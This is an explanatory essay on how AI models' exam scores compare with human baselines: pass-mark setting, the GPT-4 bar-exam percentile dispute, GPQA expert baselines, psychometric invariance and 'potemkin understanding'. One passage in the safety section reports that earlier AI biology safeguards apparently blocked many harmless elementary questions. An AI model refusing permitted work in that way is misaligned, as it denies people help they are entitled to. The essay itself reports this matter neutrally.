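A good mark on fresh questions still has to be compared with something. Kumar and colleagues compared the models with a 60 per cent pass mark and with PhD candidates. A pass mark is somebody's judgement of what is good enough, so only the comparison with candidates requires human scores.

### How examiners choose a pass mark

A pass mark can be absolute or relative, as *Standard setting* explains. Under an absolute standard, candidates pass if they do well enough, regardless of how others did, while under a relative standard, such as passing the top 80 per cent, the result depends on how they compare with the group. A fixed 60 per cent and a mark that a panel works out separately for each exam paper are both absolute standards.

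Every method of setting a pass mark involves judgement. Zieky and Perie write in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that there is no "true" pass mark, so even a perfectly trained panel could not find one. The panel can still give reasons for its choice.

The best-known method takes its name from the psychometrician William Angoff. Judges imagine a borderline student, one who only just deserves to pass, and estimate the probability that this student would answer each question correctly. According to *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, judges who struggle with this can imagine 100 borderline students and estimate how many would get the question right. The pass mark is the sum of the average estimates:

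$$\text{pass mark} = \sum_{i}\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}p_{ij}$$

where J is the number of judges and p with the subscripts i and j is judge j's estimate for question i.

For long questions with partial credit, judges can estimate the borderline student's mark instead. Suppose three professors do this for an exam with four equally weighted questions, each marked out of 100:

| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
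|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering stock | 85 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Spread of a virus | 70 | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| Choosing products | 55 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| Stability of a queue | 50 | 40 | 45 | 45 |

The average, 60 per cent, is the pass mark. The first judge alone would have set it at 65 and the second at about 56. Replacing the stock question with one as hard as the queue question would lower the pass mark to about 51, while replacing the queue question with a second easy one would raise it to about 69. A fixed pass mark of 60 would be too strict for the harder paper and too lenient for the easier one.

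The choice of pass mark can change the result for many candidates. The Korean medical licensing exam has long used 60 per cent, which Kim, Kang and Park (2022) call arbitrary in *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*. They had 14 specialists go through the 320 questions of the 2022 written exam and decide whether a borderline candidate would get each one right. The panel's first pass mark was 217 correct answers, or 67.8 per cent. Over four more rounds, the judges saw how much they disagreed and what share of the candidates would pass, and they lowered the mark to 198, or 61.9 per cent, close to the conventional 192. Lowering it from 217 to 192 would let about 280 more of the 3,305 candidates pass.

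The conventional pass mark of 60 was much further off for two mock nursing exams, also in Korea. *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams* (Yim and Shin, 2020) reports that a panel of 16 nursing professors arrived at pass marks of 74.4 and 76.8.

*Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* objects to Angoff's method on the grounds that it is practically impossible to estimate how likely a borderline candidate is to get a question right. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* adds that judges may have very different candidates in mind, and that specialists may not know what a generalist should know. These objections are fair, but using a fixed convention doesn't avoid them; it only means setting the mark without looking at the questions.

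A fixed pass mark of 60 per cent may work at Columbia, because a committee writes the exam every year and can try to make 60 a reasonable minimum. It may not suit eight questions picked from past exams. If a panel decided that a borderline student would average 80 on those eight, o1 and o3-mini would still pass comfortably, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pass by less than five points.

Physics departments' pass marks range from 40 to 70 per cent, according to Zhao and colleagues. If we treat the share of text-only test problems that a model solves as its exam mark, 14 of the 53 models they tested would pass at 40 per cent and 10 would pass at 70. GPT-6 Astra would pass at any mark in that range, but whether DeepSeek-R1 would pass with its 61.5 per cent depends on the department.

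### What a pass can hide

*Angoff anchor statements* describes a pass mark as the threshold a candidate has to meet "in order to progress". Someone with 61 and someone with 99 both pass, and the department has no need to distinguish between them. Knowing that a candidate passed is therefore very little evidence of how good they are.

An average can also hide a failed topic. A student who gets 100 on three questions and zero on the fourth averages 75. Testing specialists call this compensatory scoring, because strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Conjunctive scoring instead requires a minimum score in each part. The Korean medical exam combines the two: candidates need 60 per cent overall and at least 40 per cent in every subject.

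DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the smaller models that Zhao and colleagues tested, solves 42.2 per cent of the text-only problems overall, enough to pass at 40 per cent. But it solves only 33.9 per cent of those in quantum mechanics and 37.0 per cent of those in electromagnetism, and falls just short of 40 per cent in classical mechanics. It would fail under a rule like the Korean one with a minimum of 40 per cent in every subject. GPT-6 Astra would pass under that rule, because it solves 80.4 per cent of the problems in optics, its weakest area.

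The Columbia averages don't include any failed questions either. But under a rule that set a minimum mark for each subject, the models would also need marks in the subjects they didn't take.

### From a pass to parity with candidates

To rank a model against PhD candidates, we need to know how they scored. Kumar and colleagues know only that candidates regularly scored around 60 or lower.

This is real evidence, but only about the bottom of the distribution. Imagine two groups of ten students whose marks on these questions were:

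- Group A: 57, 61, 64, 68, 70, 73, 76, 79, 83, 88
- Group B: 57, 61, 88, 93, 95, 96, 97, 98, 99, 100

Both groups have one failing mark and one just above the pass mark, so both fit the paper's description. In group A, o1's 94.5 would be the best score, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 84.63 would be higher than the scores of nine of the ten students. In group B, o1 would outscore only four students and Claude only two.

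Group A is more believable because the exam is supposed to be hard, and it would be odd to call it hard if most students scored 95 or more. I would guess that o1 and o3-mini did better than most students would have, but I am much less sure about Claude. This guess relies on the exam's reputation, and the study's claim of parity covers all three models.

Kumar and colleagues explain that students become PhD candidates only after they pass the exam. A failing mark therefore belongs to a student who was not yet a candidate and could become one only by passing a later attempt. Only the borderline passes are direct evidence about candidates, and they show that some candidates scored lower than the models when they took the exam.

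The division could settle much of this without releasing any questions by publishing the median and quartiles of past students' marks on these eight questions, if it still has the scripts. Some newer claims of parity do refer to a measured human result. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims "human parity" on a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3 because the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. That baseline is still open to questions about who the people were and how hard they tried.

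### The dispute over GPT-4's bar exam score

Even when human scores are available, the choice of comparison group can decide how well a model appears to do. The best-documented case is the Uniform Bar Exam, which law graduates in many American states must pass to practise. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essays and two practical writing tasks.

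OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 298 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which placed it at about the 90th percentile of test takers. This result became one of the most widely repeated facts about the model.

The body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, so the figure had to come from somewhere else. The researchers who had run the simulation used a chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, which was similar. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, points out that most people who take the February exam have already failed in July. In Illinois, the median was about 264 in February and 282 in July. He therefore recalculated GPT-4's percentile for other groups:

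| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written section |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

All four rows use the same answers and score. GPT-4 ranked near the top of a group made up mostly of people who had failed before, and slightly below the middle of the group that went on to become lawyers.

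The last row comes from a simple calculation. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 287.6, and estimated its width from the pass rate in New York. He then removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. On this curve, about 31 per cent of first-timers score below 270 and about 62 per cent score below GPT-4, so the share of successful candidates below GPT-4 is

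$$\frac{0.62-0.31}{1-0.31}\approx 0.45$$

His abstract gives the 48th percentile, the figure in his table for a score of 300, instead of the 45th. Near the middle of a group, such percentiles are sensitive to small differences in score. Among people who passed, going from 290 to 300 points moves a candidate from the 31st to the 48th percentile.

Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, two of the researchers behind the original figure, stood by it. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reports that they considered it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared the model with people who took the exam before the pandemic, when students may have been better prepared. Neither point addresses the objection that February test-takers are largely people who have failed before.

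Martínez's figures are also rough, because he had to assume the shape and width of the curve. His estimate for the written section is the least certain, because the people who marked GPT-4's essays didn't use the official marking scheme. If GPT-4 had scored nine points lower on that section, its percentile there among first-timers would have dropped from the 42nd to the 24th.

None of this undermines the claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam. The original researchers put its score at 297, and the highest pass mark in the country is Arizona's 273, according to Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*. The dispute changed only the comparison with people, from "better than nine out of ten" to "about average or slightly below".

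Which row to use depends on the claim being tested. Martínez, quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, said that first-time test-takers are the most accurate comparison in general, but that people who passed are the best one for a claim about actual lawyers. By the same reasoning, a claim about PhD candidates needs a comparison with students who passed the qualifying exam.

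### Several expert baselines for one science test

GPQA, the multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, also has more than one human baseline. People who had or were working towards PhDs wrote the questions, and other experts in the same field tried to answer them. These experts got 65 per cent right, or 74 per cent after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got only 34 per cent, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Random guessing would give 25 per cent.

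Developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which the original experts scored about 81 per cent. That figure overestimates what a new expert would score, because the test's creators chose the questions partly because these experts had answered them correctly. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, lowered the models' scores.

OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1, and they got 69.7 per cent on Diamond. o1 got 77.3 per cent with one attempt per question, almost eight points more than OpenAI's experts and about four fewer than the original ones. OpenAI's baseline is probably fairer, since nobody had selected the questions to suit its experts. But OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement how many experts took part, how long they had or what they could look up.

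o1's scores also varied widely by subject, with 92.8 per cent in physics, 69.2 per cent in biology and 64.7 per cent in chemistry. It outscored the experts overall, but one would need the experts' scores by subject to know whether it beat the chemists in chemistry.

OpenAI said the result did not mean that o1 was more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only that it was better at solving "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve". The evidence supports this limited version of the knowledge claim reasonably well. The first paragraph of the same announcement contains a more memorable phrase, "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy".

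The choice of baseline matters less for later models. In its own tests, Epoch AI measured 84.5 per cent for GPT-5 and 87.0 per cent for Grok 4, both released in 2025, with standard errors of about two points. On questions of this kind, both models scored far above OpenAI's individual experts and probably above the original ones as well. The companies' own figures, 85.7 and 87.5 per cent, were nearly the same, so self-reporting doesn't explain the high scores.

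A human baseline can also combine the results of several people. In Anthropic's BioMysteryBench, a 2026 test of data analysis in biology, a task is "human-solvable" if at least one of up to five experts found the right answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that 76 tasks were human-solvable and that no expert solved the other 23. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82.6 per cent on the human-solvable tasks.

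By definition, the experts together solved all of those 76, so the model did worse than the panel as a whole. It may well have done better than a typical member. If each of five experts had an independent 40 per cent chance of solving a task, at least one would solve it 92 per cent of the time. Another panel might also have solved some of the remaining 23, which would then count as human-solvable.

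### Unequal conditions

People and models rarely take a test under the same conditions, and the differences don't all favour the same side.

Time is the most obvious difference between the model and human candidates. GPT-4 reportedly finished the twelve-hour bar exam in six minutes (Alexander, 2024, *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*). Speed is an advantage if the question is whether the model could do useful work. But a time limit can lower people's marks even when they know the material, so a gap in marks may exaggerate the gap in knowledge.

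Access to reference material is harder to compare. GPT-4 was trained on far more law than any candidate has read, but without a search tool it can't check a rule any more than a student can, and it may get the rule wrong. Martínez therefore goes a little too far in arguing that GPT-4 takes a closed-book exam more or less "open-book" because it absorbed so much text in training. On GPQA, the people from outside the field had the advantage because they could use the web, but they still did poorly.

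Repeated attempts can raise a model's score considerably. On the AIME mathematics competition, o1 averaged 11.1 out of 15 with a single attempt per problem. It scored 13.9 with 1,000 attempts per problem and a program to choose among them. OpenAI compared the second score with human results and said it placed the model among the top 500 students in the country, although those students did not have 1,000 attempts at each problem.

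A related model competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, which put it at the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. This comparison is much better than the one on AIME because OpenAI reported both scores and said which one followed the rules.

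The instructions can matter nearly as much as the number of attempts. When Martínez just told GPT-4 to answer the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, it got 70.9 per cent right. With a fuller prompt that included worked examples, it got 79.5 per cent. Among people who passed the exam, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles for this section. The fuller prompt seems fair, since human candidates know what exam they are taking and have practised on sample questions.

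Low motivation usually lowers the human scores in these comparisons. Law graduates gain little from scoring above the pass mark, as Martínez notes, so many may sensibly stop revising once they expect to pass. A model's high percentile then partly reflects their decision not to study more. The same applies to doctoral students if their department records only pass or fail. Paid volunteers in a baseline study have even less at stake, unless the researchers reward correct answers.

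Finally, people specialise, so their scores depend on whether the questions are in their field. On GPQA, experts scored 65 per cent in their own field, while able people from other fields scored 34 per cent. A model that answers questions in physics, chemistry and biology will look superhuman next to any one scientist answering all three, even if a specialist could beat it in each subject. The fair comparison for a claim about PhD-level knowledge of a field is with people from that field. The timing of the test matters too, because a student who has just revised for a qualifying exam may do better on it than they would three years into a dissertation.

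These differences matter much less to whether a model passed the exam than to whether a difference in marks shows who knows more. If a department allows three hours and a page of notes, a model that answers well enough within those rules would pass, however it produced its answers.

### Expert baselines in safety reports

AI companies also use expert baselines to decide how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety testing, covers several tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. On one of them, a set of virology questions that include images, the model scored 0.574 against an expert baseline of 0.221, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card.

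The model scored 2.6 times as high as the experts, which looks alarming on its own. But Anthropic also ran a trial of how much the model helped people write a virology protocol, the detailed instructions for a piece of laboratory work. The protocols contained 4.3 critical failures on average, down from 6.6 with an earlier model, and none was complete. More than a dozen experts also probed the model, and their median rating of how much it helped was 2 out of 4. They found that it saved meaningful time but didn't consistently offer new insights.

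Experts scored only 22 per cent, which may mean that the test demands obscure knowledge that a working virologist would look up or ask a colleague about. If so, a model's large lead over experts on the test could translate into a much smaller advantage in a laboratory.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of Anthropic's assessment of a later model, notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds make known biological or chemical weapons. Whether a model can replace expert researchers or significantly speed up their work is still an open question, and the review recommends new tests and more trials with people to help answer it.

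Testing specialists distinguish two kinds of wrong result. A false competent is someone who passes without having the ability, and a false incompetent is someone who has the ability but fails. With models, either mistake can cause harm.

Martínez worries that if people wrongly concluded that a model is as good as an expert, lawyers would rely on it for work it can't do and represent their clients badly, judges would misapply the law, and people without a lawyer would argue their own cases with bad advice. Law students might also stop developing skills that they believe a machine has already mastered. In biology, overestimating a model leads to restrictions that hinder harmless work. R&D World reports that Anthropic's updated biology safeguards trigger 85 per cent less often on harmless elementary questions in biology and medicine than the previous ones, which suggests that the earlier safeguards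 blocked many of these questions.

The opposite mistake could be much worse in biology. A company that wrongly decides its model is less capable than an expert may release it without adequate safeguards, and someone could use it to make a weapon before anybody notices. In cybersecurity, OpenAI acted before it was certain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company further tightened its internal security when it determined that the model might reach its highest level of hacking ability. It paused work that didn't comply with the new safeguards until it did. If the model had turned out to be weaker, OpenAI would have lost some time and money.

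Underestimating a model's ability has less dramatic consequences in ordinary professional work. A law firm may pay people for work that a model could do, or a university may keep setting take-home exams that a chatbot can pass.

Zieky and Perie advise policymakers to ask, before they settle on a pass mark, whether it is better to pass a student who deserves to fail or to fail one who deserves to pass. For a model, the answer depends on what the score is used to decide. A score well above an expert baseline can justify putting safeguards on a model while the company investigates further, because a false alarm does relatively little harm. It doesn't justify letting the model advise a client or run an experiment without an expert checking its work.

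## Whether the exam measures the same ability in a model as in a student

A model and a student who get the same mark on the same new questions, under the same rules, may not know the subject equally well. Concluding that they do requires an assumption about exams that holds reasonably well for students but may not hold for models.

A qualifying exam tests only a small part of what the examiners care about. To answer the Columbia practice question, a student has to derive two formulas about a queue. A professor who sees a good answer infers that the student could also read a diagram of a similar system and would recognize a negative waiting time in a program's output as an error. The exam can leave out these other skills because people usually learn them all together, so a student who can derive the formulas nearly always has the rest.

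Models learn differently from students, so their skills may come in different combinations. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Wyoming judge who sanctioned three lawyers for citing court cases that an AI system had made up. Few people who know enough law to pass the bar exam would invent a precedent, so the exam doesn't need to check for it.

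### Equal ability, equal marks

Testing specialists call the assumption measurement invariance. The standard definition, which the psychometrician William Meredith gave in 1993, is

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

Here X is a test-taker's marks on the questions, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the ability the test is meant to measure, and g is the test-taker's group, such as students or models. F is the distribution of the marks, meaning how likely each possible set of marks is, and the vertical bar means "given". The equation means that if we knew a test-taker's ability, also knowing their group would not help us predict their marks.

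The exam is invariant if a model and a student of equal ability can expect the same marks. Models can still score higher on average if they are more able than students. Invariance would fail if, for example, a badly drawn diagram made the model lose marks for reasons unrelated to queues. The model would also gain marks it hadn't earned on a question it saw in training.

Nobody can observe ξ, so researchers have to check invariance indirectly. One common way uses the Rasch model, which gives the probability of a right answer as

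$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b the difficulty of the question. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50 per cent. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73 per cent.

The formula assumes that each question has the same difficulty, b, for people and models. Researchers can test this by estimating b separately from people's answers and from models' answers. If the test works the same way for both groups, the two sets of difficulties should largely agree, even if one group is much better overall. Strong disagreement is therefore good evidence that the test works differently for them. Agreement wouldn't prove that both groups use the same ability, since long questions, for example, might be hard for people and models for different reasons.

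### Two candidates with 70 per cent

Suppose a student and a model take the same six-question exam. The student's marks follow the department's usual pattern, and the model's marks are averaged over many attempts, so neither pattern is a fluke.

| Question | Student | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Read the arrival rates off a hand-drawn diagram | 100 | 40 |
| Spot a detail that makes no difference | 90 | 50 |
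| Explain why irregular service causes longer waits | 80 | 60 |
| Apply the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula | 60 | 80 |
| Prove that the queue settles down | 50 | 90 |
| Work out a page-long integral | 40 | 100 |
| Average | 70 | 70 |

Both pass with 70. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and next year's exam has only questions like the first three. The student would average 90 and pass, while the model would average 50 and fail. If the exam had only questions like the last three, the results would be reversed.

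The professors' usual inferences also fail for the model. In this department, practically everyone who can do the integral can read the diagram, since the integral is the hardest question on the exam and the diagram is the easiest. A professor who heard only that the model got full marks on the integral would wrongly assume it could read the diagram too.

He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024) showed in *Psychometric Alignment* that two sets of answers can have identical total scores but very different question difficulties. They took 150 students' results on 50 school mathematics questions and randomly shuffled each student's right and wrong answers among the questions, which left every student's total unchanged. The question difficulties estimated before and after the shuffle had a correlation of only 0.07. When they simulated two groups of 150 for whom the questions worked the same way, the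 correlation was about 0.9.

### Are the same questions hard for people and models?

On real exams, the agreement falls somewhere between these two figures, and it varies a lot.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested 18 openly available models on more than a thousand multiple-choice questions from American school tests and Cambridge English exams. It compared the probability that a model gave to the right answer with the share of people who chose it. Agreement was best on the easiest group of Cambridge reading questions, where correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. On some history questions for fourth-graders, the correlation was negative for some models, which tended to give the right answer a higher probability on questions that children found harder.

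Similarly, for competition mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of about −0.52 between how hard people rated the problems and how often models solved them. Perfect agreement would be −1, because accuracy should fall as difficulty rises.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models, including GPT-5, to predict how hard people found Cambridge reading questions and questions from the US medical licensing exam and the SAT college admission test. The average correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.28, and only 0.13 for the medical questions. The models' own right and wrong answers predicted human difficulty even less well. Many questions that people found hard were trivial for the models, and the models' difficulty predictions agreed more with one another than with the human results.

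Some results are closer to the human pattern. On Brazil's university entrance exam, *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (2024) finds that the distance between models' and students' answers depended mostly on how many students got the question right. Even so, the models' answers didn't match those of any group of students. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) summarizes the research as showing that models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but that this varies widely between subjects and tests.

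Low correlations are hard to interpret for strong models. A model that gets 98 per cent of the questions right makes too few mistakes to show which questions are hard for it, so the correlation will be low even if those mistakes are on questions that students find hard. The studies used school tests, licensing exams and competitions, not doctoral exams.

At Columbia, both o1 and o3-mini got their lowest marks on the seventh question. Old exam scripts would show how students did on it. If students also do worst on that question, this would be weak evidence that the exam works similarly for models and students, but if they usually find it the easiest, that would be a warning that it may not.

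### A drone over a river

The most detailed comparison comes from physics. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 21 multiple-choice questions about how motion looks from different moving viewpoints. The test wasn't public, so the models can't have memorised it. Each model answered each question 30 times. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 89 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 73 per cent, while 267 first-year physics students averaged 62 per cent.

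In one question, a man on a bridge watches a boat go along a river while a drone flies straight across it. The student has to say whether the drone's speed is greater, smaller or the same when seen from the boat. If the drone flies at speed u and the boat moves at speed v, the speed seen from the boat is

$$\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$$

which is always greater than u. About 84 per cent of the students got this right. GPT-5.2 got it wrong all 30 times, and each time chose the option that nobody could tell without knowing the speeds.

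In its written answers, the model wrongly described the drone in the diagram as flying partly along the river, then applied the correct physics to that description. Its reasoning mode was off in the main test. Turning it on raised the model's overall average to about 85 per cent but left the score on this question near zero.

On another question, about a pendulum in free fall, only about 31 per cent of the students were right. GPT-5.2 was right in 60 per cent of its attempts, and both Gemini models were right every time.

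The model and the students also differed in their wrong answers. GPT-5.2 made at least one mistake on 11 of the 21 questions. On four of these, its most common wrong answer was the same as the students', but it gave that answer in at most 20 per cent of its attempts. On the other seven, which accounted for most of its mistakes, its most common wrong answer differed from the students'. It also tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while the students' wrong answers were spread over several options.

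The students took the test in Italian and the models took it in English, and one word in the translation greatly changed GPT-5.2's results on the first question. The translation used "comoving", which has a special meaning in the theory of relativity. GPT-5.2 got the question wrong in 97 per cent of attempts, while 87 per cent of students had answered it correctly. When the researchers used "attached" instead, GPT-5.2 was right in 80 per cent of attempts.

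A professor who saw only the averages would conclude that GPT-5.2 understood the topic somewhat better than the typical student. That is probably right about the physics. But the professor would also expect GPT-5.2 to do well on the drone question, since a student who scored 73 per cent overall would very probably get it right.

Most of these failures came from misread drawings, so they are weaker evidence about a written exam without figures. The scope for such unexpected failures is also much smaller with Gemini 3 Flash, which scored above 50 per cent on every question and 100 per cent on 17 of them. A very high score rules out large weaknesses on the kinds of question in the test, but it doesn't show that a model has the same ability as a student.

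### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop using human tests to attribute human traits to models. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean it was dead.

Sühr and colleagues begin with how specialists build a test. The designers choose a trait, write questions that should reflect it, try them on a sample of the people they want to test, and keep the questions whose answers correlate as expected. This process establishes the link between score and trait for that population. In another population, the link may not hold, and the trait itself may not make sense. Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error", roughly a mistake about what kind of thing one is measuring, to assume that both carry over.

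Their worked example uses a personality test. It assumes that the answer to each statement depends on a trait in a simple way:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here Xᵢ is the answer to statement i, αᵢ is a constant, ξ is the trait, and εᵢ is random noise. The loading λᵢ measures how strongly the trait affects the answer. If the test is invariant, the loadings should be the same for people and models.

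One statement on the test, that the person "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", is meant to measure open-mindedness. Its loading was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 when the researchers gave the test to GPT-4 a hundred times. With standardised scores, the square of the loading is the share of the variation that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36 per cent of the variation in people's answers and only about 6 per cent in GPT-4's.

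This evidence is weaker than it looks. The human sample is 470 people who differ in open-mindedness, while the model sample is one model answering a hundred times. One person's open-mindedness would hardly vary if they took the test a hundred times, so it couldn't explain much of the variation in their answers either. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 statements, so the researchers had to leave those out. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, and report that other set-ups, such as having the model play different characters, didn't show invariance either.

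A qualifying exam also differs greatly from a personality test. No answer to the test item "I am inventive" is correct in itself, so the answer matters only as a sign of something else, and a model can agree with the statement without being inventive. An exam answer has value in itself. If a model derives the correct condition for a stable queue, the condition is correct whatever is going on inside the model, and someone could use it to run a warehouse.

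The argument does apply to inferences that go beyond the exam questions. A professor who concludes from the derivation that the model understands queues is using the answer as a sign of something broader, much as a psychologist uses the answer about being inventive. That inference needs evidence from models, which the exam's long record with students doesn't provide.

Language models that do well on one benchmark often do well on others, much as skills tend to go together in people, but the reason may be different. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analyzed the benchmark results of a large collection of language models using the kind of statistical model that psychologists use for human abilities. The main "ability" this analysis found appeared to be a proxy for the models' size.

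If larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, a model's high exam score is some reason to expect it to outperform weaker models on other tasks. But the score doesn't show that the model will do as well on those tasks as a student who scored the same.

The title of Sühr and colleagues' paper is therefore stronger than their argument supports. The argument is a good reason to stop inferring human traits from models' scores, but not to stop giving models human exams. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people can be informative and that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. They also want a set of tests for traits that distinguish models from one another.

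They concede that nobody yet knows how to build such tests. It isn't clear whether one model should count as an individual or a population, or what would make a sample of models representative when thousands are variants of a few. AI researchers do have an advantage over psychologists because they can change a model's training or the order of the answer options and directly observe the effect on the score.

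### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains more precisely when a human exam is a fair test of whether a model understands a concept. Its examples are closer to exam material than a personality test is.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a rule that classifies every relevant example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation of "haiku" accepts every poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables and rejects everything else. People who misunderstand the concept have a different interpretation. They might think that the middle line has eight syllables, or that any three-line poem counts.

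If people only ever had these two misunderstandings, an examiner could detect either with one question, by showing a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables and asking whether it is a haiku. Anyone with either misunderstanding would say yes, so a person who says no must have the correct interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "keystone" for a smallest set of questions that no person with a misunderstanding would answer entirely correctly. They think exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways that examiners know.

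Now suppose a model has a misunderstanding that no person has, and accepts only five-seven-five poems that also rhyme. It would pass by correctly rejecting the poem with eight syllables in the middle line, but it would also reject nearly every real haiku.

The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built to impress visitors. In their notation, f is a test-taker's interpretation, f* the correct one and S the keystone. A model has potemkin understanding if

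$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S, \quad \text{but } f \neq f^*$$

Their main result is that a keystone is a valid test for models if models can have the same set of interpretations as people, meaning that models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

This condition is enough to make the exam valid, but it is stricter than necessary. If a misunderstanding that no human has leads to a wrong answer on the exam, the exam still detects it. The exam is invalid only if a model can have a misunderstanding and still answer every keystone question correctly. The paper sometimes implies that misunderstandings must be human-like, which doesn't follow from its definitions.

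### Definitions without use

To find out how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models to define each one, and treated a correct definition as the keystone. Of the 224 definitions, 94.2 per cent were correct. Models that defined a concept correctly then had to use it in three ways.

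| Task | What the model had to do | Rate in the study | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generate | Write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The last two columns differ in the first row because the researchers doubled the error rate on that task. Its questions are yes-or-no, so a model that guessed would get half of them right, and after doubling, an error rate of 1 means no better than guessing. The researchers didn't double the error rates on the other two tasks.

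In the best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme and recognize that the word didn't fit would be unlikely to choose it.

One of the seven models was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also took the Columbia exam. It got about a quarter of the classifications wrong, 23 per cent of the generated examples and 29 per cent of the edits. These results show that a model could do well on doctoral exam questions in early 2025 and still make basic mistakes with concepts it could define. They don't show that it misunderstood queues, because the concepts were different from those on the exam.

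Results differ widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. Game theory is the closest of the three to a graduate exam, and economics PhD students wrote its examples. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 9 per cent of the classifications wrong in game theory and 41 per cent wrong in psychological biases. The bias questions asked whether the author of a Reddit post showed a certain bias, and the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so some of the model's errors may be reasonable disagreements.

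Writing examples was hardest in game theory, where Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed on every concept they had defined correctly. But the conditions were demanding enough that a student who understood the concept could easily make a mistake on the first attempt. A model might have to produce a table of payoffs in which no number appeared twice and exactly three outcomes, say, were Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse.

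### How would people have done?

The main weakness of the study by Mancoridis and colleagues is its assumption that a person who can define a concept can also use it. They support this assumption with selected examples of mistakes that people wouldn't make, but they didn't measure how people do on the same tasks.

In the LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critic objects that students often memorise definitions for exams without understanding them. The critic still thinks people would have a lower error rate than the models, which seems likely for rhymes but less certain for payoff tables. The critic also complains that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. That is fair for classification, the only rate that was doubled, but the critic then halves all three rates.

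The researchers partly anticipated the objection about definitions. In an extra analysis, they required a model to answer some classification questions correctly as well as give the definition, then checked whether it could answer ten more. Requiring the extra answers helped only a little. But ten correct answers in a row is a strict standard, which a model with 90 per cent accuracy would meet only 35 per cent of the time.

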